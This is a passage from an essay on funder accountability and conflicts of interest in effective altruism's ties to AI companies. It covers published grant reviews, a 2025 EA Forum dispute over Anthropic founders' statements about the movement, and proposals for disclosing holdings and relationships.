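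Published reviews would show whether funders learn from their decisions. Open Philanthropy set good questions for its 2017 grant but does not seem to have published the answers. A review in 2020 could have explained whether the capped-profit company had strengthened or weakened the case for the grant, without revealing directors' private discussions. Funders could commit to a review date so that they cannot quietly skip the review if the result is embarrassing. They would still be judging their own decisions, which is a reason to have someone else write it.

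### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's candour

A 2025 dispute on the EA Forum showed how hard it can be to agree on what frankness requires. Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell had distanced Anthropic from effective altruism in interviews with Wired, and a critic replied with a list of the company's links to the movement. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first 70 people to sign a charitable giving pledge popular with effective altruists. All three members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time had ties to the movement, as did several early investors. The critic thought it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong links, and trusted the founders less as a result, but did not mind whether they called themselves effective altruists.

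One defender pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that the movement had changed a lot since. The two quotations totalled only 44 words, and the Wired article had described some of the links. People can also stop identifying with a movement without lying about their past. Another participant accepted this but objected to playing down the past.

An Anthropic employee who identified with effective altruism thought the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee found the quotations misleading in isolation and would not have said the same thing, but thought many of the critics were being uncharitable to people whom journalists might quote out of context.

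Daniela Amodei had also said that she was not an expert on effective altruism. A reader found this hard to believe and quoted a personal web page from 2017 on which she and Karnofsky had expressed enthusiasm for it. Others thought it was unfair to quote the page. One said that several people had turned down leadership jobs in the movement because they did not want people on the forum to pick over their private lives. Someone replied that people with great power over the future of AI should expect more scrutiny than ordinary employees.

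Shareholdings, grants, board seats and close family ties are better subjects for disclosure rules than the labels that much of the argument was about, because nobody can check whether a founder still feels like an effective altruist. Information about these interests and relationships is also more useful to a donor, and a company can disclose it without claiming allegiance to any movement. Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement about Karnofsky's housemates and fiancée was awkward, but readers knew which relationships to take into account.

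Another participant thought the effective altruism movement had its own conflict of interest. If effective altruists expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund their work, they may go easy on the company, criticise OpenAI more harshly, or favour policies that help Anthropic. Even if none of this happens, outsiders may discount what they say. The participant suggested separating funders who have ties to Anthropic from the people who choose grants, but wasn't sure how well this would work. Funders could at least publish their holdings in AI companies alongside their grants, which Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have not fully done.
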